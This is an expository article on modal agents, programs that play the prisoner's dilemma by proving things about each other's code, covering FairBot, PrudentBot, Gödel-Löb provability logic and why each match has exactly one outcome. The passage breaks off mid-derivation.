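# Deciding games between modal agents with provability logic

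## Programs that read each other's code, and what they can prove

Modal agents are idealised computer programs that play a game once, after each has read the other's source code. Each picks its move according to what a fixed mathematical theory can prove about the opponent. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) introduced them to study how two players who know each other's decision procedure can cooperate where standard game theory predicts that they will betray each other. The name comes from modal logic, the family of logics that deal with phrases like "it is necessary that". The modal logic used here deals with "it is provable that" and is called Gödel-Löb provability logic, or GL.

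### The game

In the prisoner's dilemma two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D), without seeing the other's choice. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives these payoffs, with Row's number first:

| | Column plays C | Column plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays C | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Row plays D | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Row gains a point by defecting whatever Column does, getting 3 instead of 2 if Column cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if Column defects. The same is true for Column. So both defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 2 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of strategies where neither player gains by switching alone.

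Anatol Rapoport suggested a way out in the 1960s. Two fully rational players in the same position will reason alike, so they are really choosing between 2 each and 1 each. Douglas Hofstadter later named this "superrationality". Many decision theorists reject it because Row's choice doesn't cause Column's. Howard avoided this dispute by replacing the players with programs. He also replaced the vague assumption that each player knows the other is rational with a precise one, that each can read the other's algorithm. He took the idea from the economist Ken Binmore, who had proposed games between players with their own code numbers written on their foreheads, but who still thought cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma was irrational.

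In the new game, one player submits a program X and the other a program Y. X receives Y's source code as input, Y receives X's, and each returns C or D. The table then gives each player's payoff. X(Y) stands for the sentence "X cooperates with Y", and a match is the pair X(Y), Y(X). Two programs ignore their input: CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and DefectBot, which always defects.

Defecting still beats cooperating against any fixed move, but here the opponent's move can depend on the code of the program it faces. The old argument for defection therefore no longer makes DefectBot the obvious program to submit.

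### Two designs that fail

Most programmers would first think of simulation, where a program runs its opponent with its own code as input and responds to the resulting move. This works against an opponent that doesn't simulate. When two simulators meet, X runs Y, which runs X, and so on, so neither ever returns a move. Howard considered a program that simulates its opponent for N steps, copies the move if one appears, and defects otherwise. Every match then ends, but two such programs with the same N both defect, since N steps aren't enough to simulate a program that itself spends N steps simulating. A program with a larger N can predict one with a smaller N, and for every program there is another that can predict it.

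Howard's solution is a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. R. P. McAfee had found the same solution independently in an unpublished paper of 1984. Howard called the program MIRROR, but it is known as CliqueBot in the literature on modal agents. The program must contain a description of itself without growing forever, a kind of self-reference that programmers call quining. Howard first shows how to do this in plain English, with a set of instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. The instructions are to check that the first part of the other text matches the quoted passage and that the rest is a quoted copy of the first part. Howard's appendix does the same in 37 lines of BASIC.

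CliqueBots can outscore DefectBots in a tournament. If five of each play and everyone meets everyone else once, each DefectBot gets 1 point from each of its nine matches, for a total of 9. Each CliqueBot gets 2 from each of the other four CliqueBots and 1 from each of the five DefectBots, for a total of 13. Slepnev's draft *Loebian cooperation version 2* explains that a pair of CliqueBots is also a Nash equilibrium of the program game, because any other program that replaces one of them meets a defection and earns at most 1 instead of 2. CliqueBot is also unexploitable, which means that it never cooperates with an opponent that defects.

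Small changes to a program's text can break this cooperation. Howard noticed that inserting a few spaces in one line, with the matching change in the quoted part, produces a new program that works just as well but defects against the old one. Adding a comment or using a different scheme for turning formulas into numbers has the same effect. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues point out in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that Howard's and McAfee's own agents would have defected against each other. Howard's was written in BASIC and McAfee's was a formula of recursion theory, so their texts did not match.

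One patch, suggested by Howard, is to compare only the subroutine that plays the game, so that two programs can differ in everything else. Nakayama, in *Kinship-Recognition and Self-Sacrifice in Prisoners' Dilemma*, widened the test so that a program recognises similar programs as kin, though separate families still don't recognise each other. One could also give the program a list of approved partners. In each case the program's author, rather than the program, has to work out beforehand which programs should count as partners.

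### Acting on a proof

In 2010 Vladimir Slepnev, a Google engineer, posted a puzzle called *AI cooperation in practice* on the forum LessWrong. In the puzzle, two programs can each read the other's source code. Each program searches every possible proof up to some enormous length for one showing that the two programs return the same value. It returns 1 if it finds such a proof and 0 if it doesn't. Slepnev argued that both programs return 1, but warned readers that he had studied the subject for four days.

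Later work settled on a simpler test. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with FairBot, and defects otherwise. LaVictoire traced this agent to Slepnev's post when announcing the joint paper in June 2013.

A program can prove things about another program without running it, so the regress need not start. Reading CooperateBot's one instruction is enough to prove that it cooperates, whatever its input would do if run. Proofs also depend only on what a program does, so spaces and comments in the code make no difference. According to LaVictoire and colleagues, a FairBot written in BASIC and a FairBot specified in recursion theory would cooperate with each other, but the two original CliqueBots would not.

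Slepnev showed that FairBot cooperates with itself, though this case is less clear. Each copy cooperates if it can prove that the other does. Mutual cooperation fits this rule, but at first sight so does mutual defection, with each copy failing to find a proof because the other has failed too. The copies cooperate because of Löb's theorem, which concerns what mathematical theories can prove about their own proofs.

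### Peano Arithmetic, and how it can talk about programs

The agents' proofs are written in Peano Arithmetic (PA). Its axioms are basic facts about zero, adding one, addition and multiplication, together with the principle of induction. A proof in PA is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a rule of logic. A simple program can check a proof, though finding one may take ingenuity.

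The language of PA refers only to numbers, but a fixed, mechanical scheme can assign a number to every string of symbols, including sentences and proofs. The relation between a proof and the sentence it proves then becomes a relation between two numbers, and PA can express it because a program can check it. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* explains this in detail. □φ abbreviates the arithmetical sentence "some number codes a proof of φ in PA". Source code is also a string of symbols, so PA can express that X returns C when its input is the code of Y.

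Barasz and colleagues define the agents themselves as formulas of arithmetic with a blank for a number. Filling the blank in X with the code of Y gives the sentence X(Y), and X cooperates with Y if that sentence is true. This removes the limit on proof length, because an agent acts on whether a proof of any length exists, which no real program could always determine. LaVictoire and colleagues describe such agents as consulting an oracle, and call the unlimited computing power a conceptual simplification. They defend it by pointing out that the relevant theorems have versions for proofs of bounded length, so one can build working programs that behave the same way if the bound is large enough, though the computations might still be hopelessly long.

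FairBot's definition mentions FairBot, which looks circular. The diagonal lemma makes it legitimate. For any formula F(x) with a blank x, there is a sentence G such that PA proves

G ↔ F(the code of G).

In words, G holds exactly when its own code number has the property F. This is Howard's trick with the quotation marks, applied to arithmetic instead of program texts.

### What PA cannot prove

PA is *sound* if every sentence it proves is true of the natural numbers. Mathematicians generally believe that PA is sound, and the theory of modal agents assumes it. Soundness makes FairBot unexploitable, because FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates, and so it never cooperates with an opponent that defects.

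PA cannot prove this about itself, or even the much weaker claim that it is consistent. Write ⊥ for a sentence that is always false, such as 0 = 1, and ⊤ for one that is always true. Then □⊥ means that PA proves ⊥ and is therefore inconsistent, and ¬□⊥ means that PA is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that if PA is consistent, PA does not prove ¬□⊥.

PA proves that DefectBot defects, since this follows directly from its code. There is also no proof in PA that DefectBot cooperates, but PA can't prove this. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including "DefectBot cooperates", so proving that this sentence has no proof would prove that PA is consistent, which PA can't do. For the same reason, PA can't prove that any other sentence lacks a proof, although it can confirm that a proof exists by checking it. So FairBot defects against DefectBot because there is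 no proof that DefectBot cooperates, but PA can't prove that FairBot defects.

The remedy is to add the missing assumption. PA+0 is PA itself, and PA+(n+1) is PA+n plus the axiom that PA+n is consistent. So PA+1 has the extra axiom ¬□⊥, and PA+1 does prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. The next axiom up is ¬□□⊥. To see why, note that PA+1 is inconsistent exactly when PA refutes its new axiom, which means that PA proves □⊥, and □□⊥ says just that. In general, with □^k for k boxes in a row and □^0⊥ for plain ⊥, the theory PA+n adds ¬□^n⊥ to PA. That axiom implies all the earlier ones, so "PA+n proves φ" comes out as

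□(¬□^n⊥ → φ).

If PA is sound, then each new axiom is true and every theory in the tower is sound. But none of these theories proves its own consistency, because Gödel's theorem applies to each one.

### Löb's theorem

One might hope that PA could at least prove, of particular sentences, "if this is provable, then it is true". Martin Löb showed in 1955 that it can do so only where this is no help:

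If PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ.

PA can prove □φ → φ, the statement that φ holds if PA proves it, only when PA can prove φ itself. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case where φ is ⊥. Since □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, which states that PA is consistent, PA would prove ⊥ if it proved its own consistency.

*Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* motivates Löb's theorem with a bogus proof that Santa Claus exists. The proof uses the sentence "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists." If we suppose that the sentence is true, then what it states holds and its condition is met, so Santa Claus exists. We have now shown that if the sentence is true, Santa Claus exists. That is exactly what the sentence states, so it is true, and Santa Claus exists. The argument can't be carried out in arithmetic, because no formula of PA expresses "true". If we replace "true" with "provable",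 the diagonal lemma supplies the sentence, but the step from "it is provable that Santa Claus exists" to "Santa Claus exists" now needs a justification, which the hypothesis of Löb's theorem, □φ → φ, provides.

Slepnev's 2010 post illustrates Löb's theorem with a warm-up puzzle. A program searches for a proof that it returns 1. If it finds one it returns 1, and otherwise it returns 0. The program returns 1 if the limit on proof length is generous enough, though several readers expected 0 because they thought the search would go in circles until it ran out. Let φ be the sentence "the program returns 1". The code implies that if φ is provable, the program returns 1. PA can prove this implication, written □φ → φ, so by Löb's theorem PA proves φ, and the search finds the proof. No similar argument leads to 0, because the program returns 0 only when a proof is missing, and PA can't prove that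 one is missing. FairBots cooperate with each other rather than defect because of the same asymmetry.

### From a forum puzzle to a paper

*Robust Cooperation* (2014), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, describes how the result came about. In 2012 Patrick LaVictoire, then a postdoctoral mathematician in Madison, tried to formalise a decision theory that MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had proposed, and produced an agent called Masquerade. Slepnev found a fatal flaw in the agent, of the kind that Löb's theorem causes. LaVictoire fixed the flaw by having Masquerade move up through a series of formal systems.

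LaVictoire taught Masquerade to the participants of a MIRI workshop in April 2013, and their tinkering with it led to the general notion of a modal agent. Mihály Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff wrote a program that computes what any two such agents do against each other. Near the end of the workshop, Paul Christiano came up with PrudentBot. Like FairBot, it cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, but it also requires a proof in PA+1 that the opponent defects against DefectBot. PrudentBot therefore defects against CooperateBot, while FairBot cooperates with it. LaVictoire wrote afterwards that the group had found nothing better than Masquerade until it could use Barasz and Herreshoff's program.

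The draft went up on LessWrong that June. In December, Benja Fallenstein noticed that it didn't adequately show that two modal agents' moves depend only on their logical descriptions, and supplied fixes. Barasz, Christiano, Fallenstein, Herreshoff, LaVictoire and Yudkowsky posted the revised paper in January 2014. Their shortened version, which compares Howard's program with McAfee's, appeared at a workshop of the AAAI artificial intelligence conference later that year.

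### What do two agents do?

For any two of these agents, X and Y, X(Y) is defined in terms of what is provable about Y, and Y(X) in terms of what is provable about X. A circular definition can have several solutions or none. For example, if players responded directly to each other's moves, two copycats could both cooperate or both defect, and their definitions wouldn't determine which. If a copycat met a contrarian who always does the opposite, no pair of moves would be consistent. Barasz and colleagues raise this objection against an earlier proposal by van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, which looked for consistent pairs of moves and in many interesting cases found several or none.

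Searching for the proofs doesn't help either. The search will eventually find a proof if one exists, though perhaps not within any practical time, but it will run forever if there is none. FairBot defects when there is no proof that its opponent cooperates, so the search can never confirm that FairBot defects. A clever use of Löb's theorem can settle a particular match, but the next match may need a new idea. The task is to find a routine calculation that takes only the definitions of two agents, such as FairBot and PrudentBot, and determines whether each one cooperates.

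## Writing an agent as a formula of provability logic

Barasz and colleagues describe each agent by a formula of GL, which specifies only which statements about the opponent the agent tries to prove and how its move depends on the results. They use formulas because program text is poorly suited to routine calculation, since two programs that behave the same way can look very different.

### The language of GL

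GL's language is that of ordinary propositional logic with one more symbol, the box (□). The propositional part has variables for sentences (such as p and q), the constants ⊤ and ⊥, and the usual connectives (¬, ∧, ∨, → and ↔). If φ is a formula, so is □φ. For example, □(p → q) and ¬□□⊥ are formulas. The language has no numbers, no quantifiers like "for every", and no way to mention a program's text.

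A translation of a formula into arithmetic assigns an arithmetical sentence to each variable, keeps the connectives, and replaces each □φ with a sentence expressing that PA proves the translation of φ. If p is translated as "7 is prime", then □p becomes "PA proves that 7 is prime". A closed formula has no variables, so it has only one translation.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives GL two axioms beyond the laws of propositional logic:

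□(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ)

□(□φ → φ) → □φ

The first axiom holds because a proof of φ → ψ and a proof of φ combine into a proof of ψ. The second is Löb's theorem, stated in a form that PA can prove. GL also has two rules: φ → ψ and φ together give ψ, and if φ is a theorem, so is □φ. PA proves every translation of every theorem of GL. In 1976 Robert Solovay proved the converse, that if PA proves all translations of a formula, GL proves the formula. So GL contains every general law about provability in PA that its language can express.

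Because of Löb's theorem, □φ → φ is not among these laws, although it is true for every φ if PA is sound.

*A primer on provability logic*, written for people working on modal agents, also stresses that if GL proves φ ↔ ψ, one can replace φ by ψ anywhere, even inside a box. The same holds for sentences that PA proves equivalent. It isn't enough for both sentences to be true. For example, ⊤ and ¬□⊥ are both true, yet □⊤ is true and □¬□⊥ is false, because PA doesn't prove its own consistency.

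### From pseudocode to formulas

With FB for FairBot, the rule "cooperate if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, otherwise defect" becomes

FB(X) ↔ □X(FB).

The "otherwise" is in there too, since ↔ rules out cooperation without a proof. The other three agents work the same way.

| Agent | Cooperates with X if | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | always | CB(X) ↔ ⊤ |
| DefectBot | never | DB(X) ↔ ⊥ |
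| FairBot | PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot | FB(X) ↔ □X(FB) |
| PrudentBot | PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot, and PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot | PB(X) ↔ □X(PB) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬X(DB)) |

PrudentBot searches in PA+1 for a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot, so the formula for this test has an extra ¬□⊥ inside the box. Without that ¬□⊥, PrudentBot would not cooperate with copies of itself.

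The position of the negation matters as well. PrudentBot needs a proof that X defects against DefectBot. Suppose a careless programmer only required that there be no proof that X cooperates with DefectBot:

V(X) ↔ □X(V) ∧ ¬□X(DB).

V defects against itself, even though this definition looks more lenient. If PA proved V(V), it would also prove ¬□V(DB), which states that V(DB) has no proof, and PA can't prove of any sentence that it has no proof. So PA doesn't prove V(V), and each copy defects because there is no proof that the other cooperates. FairBot defects against V for the same reason.

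Missing brackets can cause an even larger error. Arbital's *Modal combat*, an online encyclopedia entry, describes PrudentBot correctly in words but prints its condition as □[x(PB) ∧ ¬□⊥ → ¬x(DB)]. By the usual convention ∧ binds more tightly than →, so the agent would look for a proof that if x cooperates with PrudentBot and PA is consistent, then x defects against DefectBot. DefectBot never cooperates with anyone, so it passes this test trivially and the agent would cooperate with it. Adding brackets around ¬□⊥ → ¬x(DB) gives the correct formula for PrudentBot.

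### The general definition

X(FB) is a sentence of arithmetic, not a formula of GL, because GL has no notation for running one agent on another. It takes the place of a variable in a GL formula. Let p stand for "the opponent cooperates with me" and q for "the opponent cooperates with DefectBot". FairBot's formula is then □p, and PrudentBot's is □p ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬q).

Barasz and colleagues generalise this pattern. An agent X is a *modal agent of rank k* if there are modal agents Y₁, …, Yₙ of rank lower than k and a fully modalized formula φ(p, q₁, …, qₙ) such that, for every agent Z, PA proves

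X(Z) ↔ φ(Z(X), Z(Y₁), …, Z(Yₙ)).

The formula φ is fully modalized when every variable in it occurs inside a box. The list of third parties may be empty, and must be empty for an agent of rank 0. Z can be any agent, modal or not.

PA has to *prove* the equivalence because the opponent reasons about X in PA. If the equivalence were true but unprovable, nobody could use it inside a box. The definition doesn't mention X's text, so any arithmetical formula counts as a FairBot if PA proves that it meets FairBot's condition, whatever language its programmer used.

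### Why variables stand inside boxes

If PA is consistent, no agent K can copy its opponent's actual move, meaning that PA proves K(Z) ↔ Z(K) for every Z. The diagonal lemma supplies an agent Z that ignores its input and always does the opposite of what K does against Z. So Z(K) ↔ ¬K(Z), and combining this with K's rule gives K(Z) ↔ ¬K(Z), a contradiction. The underlying reason is that PA has no formula for "true", so an agent's move can depend only on what is provable about an arbitrary opponent, not on what is true.

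The same construction against FairBot gives an agent Z that does the opposite of what FairBot does against Z. Then Z(FB) ↔ ¬FB(Z), and since FB(Z) ↔ □Z(FB), we get Z(FB) ↔ ¬□Z(FB). This makes Z(FB) equivalent to "this sentence is not provable", the sentence from Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which is true but not provable in PA. So Z cooperates, and FairBot finds no proof of this and defects. There is no contradiction, because FairBot's action depends on whether PA proves that Z cooperates, which can differ from whether Z cooperates. Modal agents depend on their opponents' actions only through provability in this way, which ensures that every match between them has exactly one outcome.

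CooperateBot and DefectBot meet the requirement trivially, since ⊤ and ⊥ contain no variables.

### Why third parties have lower rank

PrudentBot's move depends on what its opponent does against DefectBot. If DefectBot's definition referred to another agent, and that agent's definition to yet another, working out a match might never end. Barasz and colleagues prevent this by requiring each third party to be simpler, meaning lower in rank, than the agent that refers to it. Rank is a whole number, so the references must eventually run out. They compare the rule to Russell's theory of types, which prevents paradoxes in set theory by sorting objects into levels.

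The rule is stricter than necessary. Two agents that cite each other would still give a finite list of matches, and *A primer on provability logic* states the fixed-point theorem for several formulas at once, which would cover that case. The problem is an endless series of agents, each citing the next. But ranks make proofs easy to organise, since one can settle the agents of rank 0 first and work upwards.

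### Why an agent needn't refer to its own move

The definition lets X consult only what its opponent does, against X and against the third parties. One might want more. Slepnev's program of 2010 looked for a proof that both players return the same value, so its condition mentions its own move. With P for "I cooperate" and Q for "the opponent cooperates with me", it is

P ↔ □(P ↔ Q).

The LessWrong post *Is there only one fairbot* points out that this agent is equivalent to FairBot. Substituting □Q for P gives □Q ↔ □(□Q ↔ Q), which holds in both directions. If PA proves Q, then it can check the proof, so it also proves □Q and therefore □Q ↔ Q. If PA proves □Q ↔ Q, then it proves □Q → Q, and by Löb's theorem it proves Q. PA can carry out this reasoning itself, so □Q solves the equation. Since such equations have a unique solution up to provable equivalence, P is provably equivalent to □Q. The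 post also shows that James Payor's condition, P ↔ □(□P → Q), gives FairBot. Under this condition, an agent cooperates if PA proves that a proof of its own cooperation would imply the opponent's cooperation.

Theorem 4.6 of Barasz and colleagues covers all cases of this kind. Suppose X's condition also mentions, inside boxes, X's own move against Z and the third parties' moves against Z. Each third party is a modal agent, so its move against Z is equivalent to a formula about what Z does, and one can substitute that formula. This leaves an equation with X(Z) on both sides, and the fixed-point theorem replaces the X(Z) on the right with a formula that doesn't contain it. X is therefore a modal agent of the same rank as before, so a designer can write conditions about anyone's move in the match and still have a modal agent.

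### Rank is not depth

Rank counts layers of third parties, while depth counts levels of nested boxes. Arbital uses "rank" for both within two paragraphs. FairBot has rank 0 and depth 1. PrudentBot has rank 1, because it refers to DefectBot, and depth 2, because ¬□⊥ is inside another box.

An agent's rank and depth can differ. A reply to *Is there only one fairbot* considers the agent that cooperates if PA proves that PA proves that its opponent cooperates, P ↔ □□Q. Its rank is 0 because it refers to no third party, but its depth is 2. It cooperates with itself by Löb's theorem, and applying the soundness of PA twice shows that it is unexploitable. It still differs from FairBot, since PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot but defects against this agent.

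### Modal agents respond only to behaviour

Two agents are behaviourally equivalent if, for every opponent, PA proves that they make the same move. By Theorem 4.8 of Barasz and colleagues, a modal agent X makes the same move against any two behaviourally equivalent agents Y and Z. X(Y) is equivalent to φ(Y(X), Y(X₁), …), and X(Z) to φ(Z(X), Z(X₁), …), where X₁ and so on are X's third parties. PA proves that the corresponding arguments of φ are equivalent, so they can be swapped inside the boxes, which gives X(Y) ↔ X(Z).

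That excludes CliqueBot. Suppose a program compares its opponent with the original CliqueBot's code, but has an extra comment in its own text. This program makes the same move as CliqueBot against every opponent, but CliqueBot cooperates with itself and defects against the commented version. The commented version cooperates with CliqueBot and gets 0, so an exploitable program can behave exactly like an unexploitable one.

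The same thing happens inside the modal class. JustBot cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot:

JB(X) ↔ □X(FB).

The right-hand side is also FairBot's condition, so JustBot and FairBot make the same move against every opponent. JustBot's move therefore depends on how X plays against FairBot rather than against JustBot itself. No modal agent can exploit this, because if JustBot cooperates with a modal X, then X cooperates with FairBot and must treat JustBot the same way. A program that compares source code can exploit it by cooperating only with the exact text of FairBot. PA proves that this program cooperates with FairBot, so JustBot cooperates with it, while the program defects against JustBot.

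A proof that an agent is safe against all modal opponents therefore doesn't show that it is safe in a tournament open to every program. FairBot and PrudentBot are safe in such a tournament because they cooperate only if they can prove that the opponent cooperates with them.

### Agents that survey every opponent

A cautious designer might want an agent that cooperates with Y only after proving that Y is unexploitable, meaning that every agent W that Y cooperates with also cooperates with Y. A modal formula can't express this condition, because it can mention only a fixed, finite list of third parties and GL has no quantifiers. A deeper obstacle is that FairBot is unexploitable and JustBot isn't, although they behave identically, so an agent that distinguished them on this ground could not be modal.

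Barasz and colleagues leave it as an open problem whether there is a tractable way to study agents with quantifiers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, once GL has quantifiers over propositions, no algorithm can decide which formulas are valid in arithmetic. With quantifiers over numbers, the straightforward extension of GL loses the fixed-point property on which the theory of modal agents rests. Vardanyan proved in 1986 that the valid formulas of this richer language have no reasonable axiomatisation. Borges and Joosten found a decidable fragment, but its only symbols besides atomic formulas and ⊤ are "and", "for every" and "it is consistent that". It has no negation, so one can't write FairBot's □p in it. One therefore can't expect the general method to work once quantifiers are added, though it may still be possible to settle a particular match by hand.

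### Formulas or programs?

A commenter on *Is there only one fairbot* disliked the formulas and proposed in 2026 to define agents as ordinary programs, in a language like Lisp. An agent would be a function of two arguments, its own code and its opponent's. It could call a function named "prove", which passes an expression to a theorem prover and returns true if the prover proves that the expression terminates with the value true. FairBot would then be a single line that calls "prove" to check that the opponent's code returns true when run on the opponent's code and FairBot's.

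A programmer can read this immediately, and the agents need no quining trick because each receives its own code as an argument. CliqueBot also takes only one line, so modal and non-modal agents can enter the same tournament. But the programmer must again keep track of what is quoted. The commenter's first version of JustBot lacked some quotation marks, and a reader's suggested correction quoted an agent's name where it needed the agent's code.

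A more serious loss is that the outcome now depends on the prover. The commenter asks only that "prove" always halt with true or false, and that it return false whenever the expression evaluates to false. A prover that always returns false meets both conditions, and two FairBots that use it defect. The commenter adds that a good prover would look for calls to "prove" inside the expression and try to find fixed points, but then most of the theory of modal agents has to be built into the prover.

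The commenter also objects that an agent might never terminate and that the mathematical version doesn't settle what happens then. This is mistaken for formulas, because X(Y) is a sentence about the natural numbers that is either true or false, and nothing has to run. The problem is real for programs, and Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, deal with it by admitting only sets of programs that halt against one another. Their programs search for proofs of at most k symbols in a fixed system, PA plus an axiom about the names of the two moves. They have checked their results in the proof assistant Lean.

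If proof searches have a length limit, one must also track proof lengths. The system can prove that a search up to length k fails, but that proof may be longer than k, so another program with the same limit may not find it. Duclaux and colleagues note that a separate Lean project, Berns's *ModalAgents*, formalises the 2014 agents with unlimited proofs and so doesn't need to track lengths.

LaVictoire and colleagues move freely between the two descriptions, since arithmetic can represent any program as a formula. Programs suit anyone who wants to run a tournament. For working out what two agents do, formulas are better, because they reduce a match to a few lines. FairBot against PrudentBot comes to this:

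FB(PB) ↔ □PB(FB)

PB(FB) ↔ □FB(PB) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬FB(DB))

FB(DB) ↔ □DB(FB)

DB(FB) ↔ ⊥

No source code is left in these lines, only four sentences and the boxes that connect them.

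## Why every match has exactly one outcome

The four lines for FairBot against PrudentBot are circular, since FB(PB) and PB(FB) depend on each other. Both are sentences about the natural numbers, so each is either true or false. The formulas of modal agents always determine which, because they put every statement about the opponent inside a box. Without this restriction, the formulas might not determine the outcome, and two programmers could follow the same formulas and get different results.

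### Players who respond directly to moves

Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, studied players without boxes. Each player submits a condition on the moves in the game, cooperates if the condition is true and defects if it is false. A pair of moves is *coherent* if each player's move agrees with that player's condition. The number of coherent outcomes depends on the conditions:

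| Player 1 cooperates exactly if | Player 2 cooperates exactly if | Coherent outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| player 2 cooperates | player 1 cooperates | two: both cooperate, or both defect |
| player 2 cooperates | player 1 defects | none |
| both cooperate | at least one cooperates | three: all except 1 cooperating while 2 defects |
| player 1 cooperates | player 2 cooperates | all four |

With many players, even telling whether a coherent outcome exists can be hard. Van der Hoek and colleagues show that this problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly.

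They don't consider missing or multiple outcomes a defect, and compare them to Nash equilibria, since a game can have several of those too. The comparison is weak. A game can have several equilibria because the players still have choices to make, but here both programs are already written and each should return one move.

Van der Hoek and colleagues also prove that there is exactly one coherent outcome if no decision depends on itself through a chain of other decisions. This condition excludes the most interesting case, where each player cooperates if the other does.

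They also try a more elaborate condition, "I cooperate exactly if my cooperating implies that he cooperates", and state that two such players can either both cooperate or both defect, but only mutual cooperation is coherent. If a player defects, "if I cooperate, he cooperates" is trivially true, so that player should have cooperated. The condition doesn't solve the general problem, because it has no coherent outcome against a player who always defects. Against that opponent, it is equivalent to "I don't cooperate", so the player would have to cooperate exactly if it defects.

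### What GL shows about PA

Modal agents' actions still depend on each other, but through what PA can prove, so one has to know what PA can prove about provability. GL's axioms imply □φ → □□φ, which means that if PA proves φ, then PA proves that it proves φ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy derives this law by substituting φ ∧ □φ for φ in Löb's axiom, □(□φ → φ) → □φ.

*Soundness* means that PA proves every translation of every theorem of GL. To show this, one checks that PA proves the translated axioms and that the rules never lead from something PA proves to something it doesn't. Only Löb's axiom is difficult to check. The encyclopedia first proves Löb's theorem. Suppose PA proves □φ → φ. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence L such that PA proves L ↔ (□L → φ).

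1. If PA proves L, then it proves □L → φ. It also proves □L, by checking the proof of L, so it proves φ. PA can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □L → □φ.
2. Together with □φ → φ, this gives a proof of □L → φ.
3. But □L → φ is equivalent to L, so PA proves L.
4. PA therefore proves □L, and by step 2 it proves φ.

A similar argument inside PA gives Löb's axiom.

The converse is called *completeness*, and Solovay proved it using possible worlds. If GL doesn't prove a formula, there is a finite arrangement of worlds in which the formula fails, and Solovay found arithmetical sentences that imitate this arrangement. For closed formulas, soundness and completeness mean that PA proves exactly what GL proves. This matters for agents that defect when there is no proof, because if GL doesn't prove a closed formula, PA doesn't either.

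### Boxed equations have one solution

Let φ(p) be a formula in which every p stands inside a box. The *fixed point theorem* states that there is a formula ψ, without p and without any new variables, such that GL proves

ψ ↔ φ(ψ).

If p was the only variable, then ψ is closed. The *uniqueness theorem* adds that any two solutions are provably equivalent.

Uniqueness in GL is not enough by itself to settle a match, because X(Y) is a sentence of arithmetic and not a formula of GL. Barasz and colleagues therefore extend uniqueness to arithmetic. They show that for any arithmetical sentences S and T, if PA proves S ↔ φ(S) and T ↔ φ(T), then PA proves S ↔ T.

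The proof is short, and Fitting (1995), in *A Program to Compute Gödel-Löb Fixpoints*, gives a version within GL. Adapted to PA, it runs like this:

1. S and T occur in φ(S) and φ(T) only inside boxes. If PA proves that S and T are equivalent, it can swap them in any proof, so the boxed parts of φ(S) and φ(T) are equivalent too. PA can establish this, so it proves □(S ↔ T) → (φ(S) ↔ φ(T)).
2. S is equivalent to φ(S) and T to φ(T), so PA proves □(S ↔ T) → (S ↔ T).
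3. By Löb's theorem, PA proves S ↔ T.

Step 1 depends on the boxes. If φ(p) were simply p, then φ(S) ↔ φ(T) would be S ↔ T, and PA can't generally infer that a sentence is true from its provability.

Given the other laws of provability, Löb's principle is necessary for the fixed points to exist. *Lewisian Fixed Points I* (2019) points out that, under those laws, the existence of solutions to all boxed equations implies the principle.

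Claudio Bernardi, Giovanni Sambin and Dick de Jongh independently discovered that solutions are unique, according to *Constructive Modalities with Provability Smack* (2017). De Jongh and Sambin also independently proved that solutions exist. In *speaking of provability logic*, a message to the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list, a logician recalled that uniqueness came first and that he had then proved existence for equations with no variable besides p. Matches between modal agents require only this case. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026) includes a proof of the full existence theorem in the proof assistant Lean.

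### The same equations with and without boxes

Two copycats give the equation p ↔ p, which every sentence satisfies. A copycat and a contrarian give p ↔ ¬p, which no sentence satisfies. With a box in front of the p on the right, each equation has exactly one solution, up to provable equivalence:

| Equation | Solutions |
|---|---|
| p ↔ p | every sentence |
| p ↔ ¬p | none |
| p ↔ □p | ⊤ |
| p ↔ ¬□p | ¬□⊥ |

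The last row is the equation for Gödel's unprovable sentence, and its solution shows that this sentence is equivalent to the consistency of PA.

The equation p ↔ □p predates modal agents. In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked what follows if a sentence is equivalent to the statement that it is provable, and Löb proved his theorem in answer. Since PA proves p ↔ □p, it proves □p → p. By Löb's theorem it then proves p, so p is equivalent to ⊤.

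When FairBot plays itself, the equation is p ↔ □p, where p means "FairBot cooperates". A solution has to make this equation *provable in PA*. Mutual defection corresponds to substituting ⊥ for p, which gives ⊥ ↔ □⊥. This is true because both sides are false, but PA can't prove it without proving its own consistency. Requiring a proof therefore rules out mutual defection and leaves mutual cooperation as the only outcome.

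This means that the author of an agent can't choose its outcomes separately from its rule. Critch and colleagues made this mistake in 2022 with a program called DIMCID, which defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the opponent's defection. They stipulated that it cooperates with CooperateBot. Let p be "DIMCID defects" and q "the opponent defects". Leaving aside the limit on proof length, the rule is

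p ↔ □(p ∨ q).

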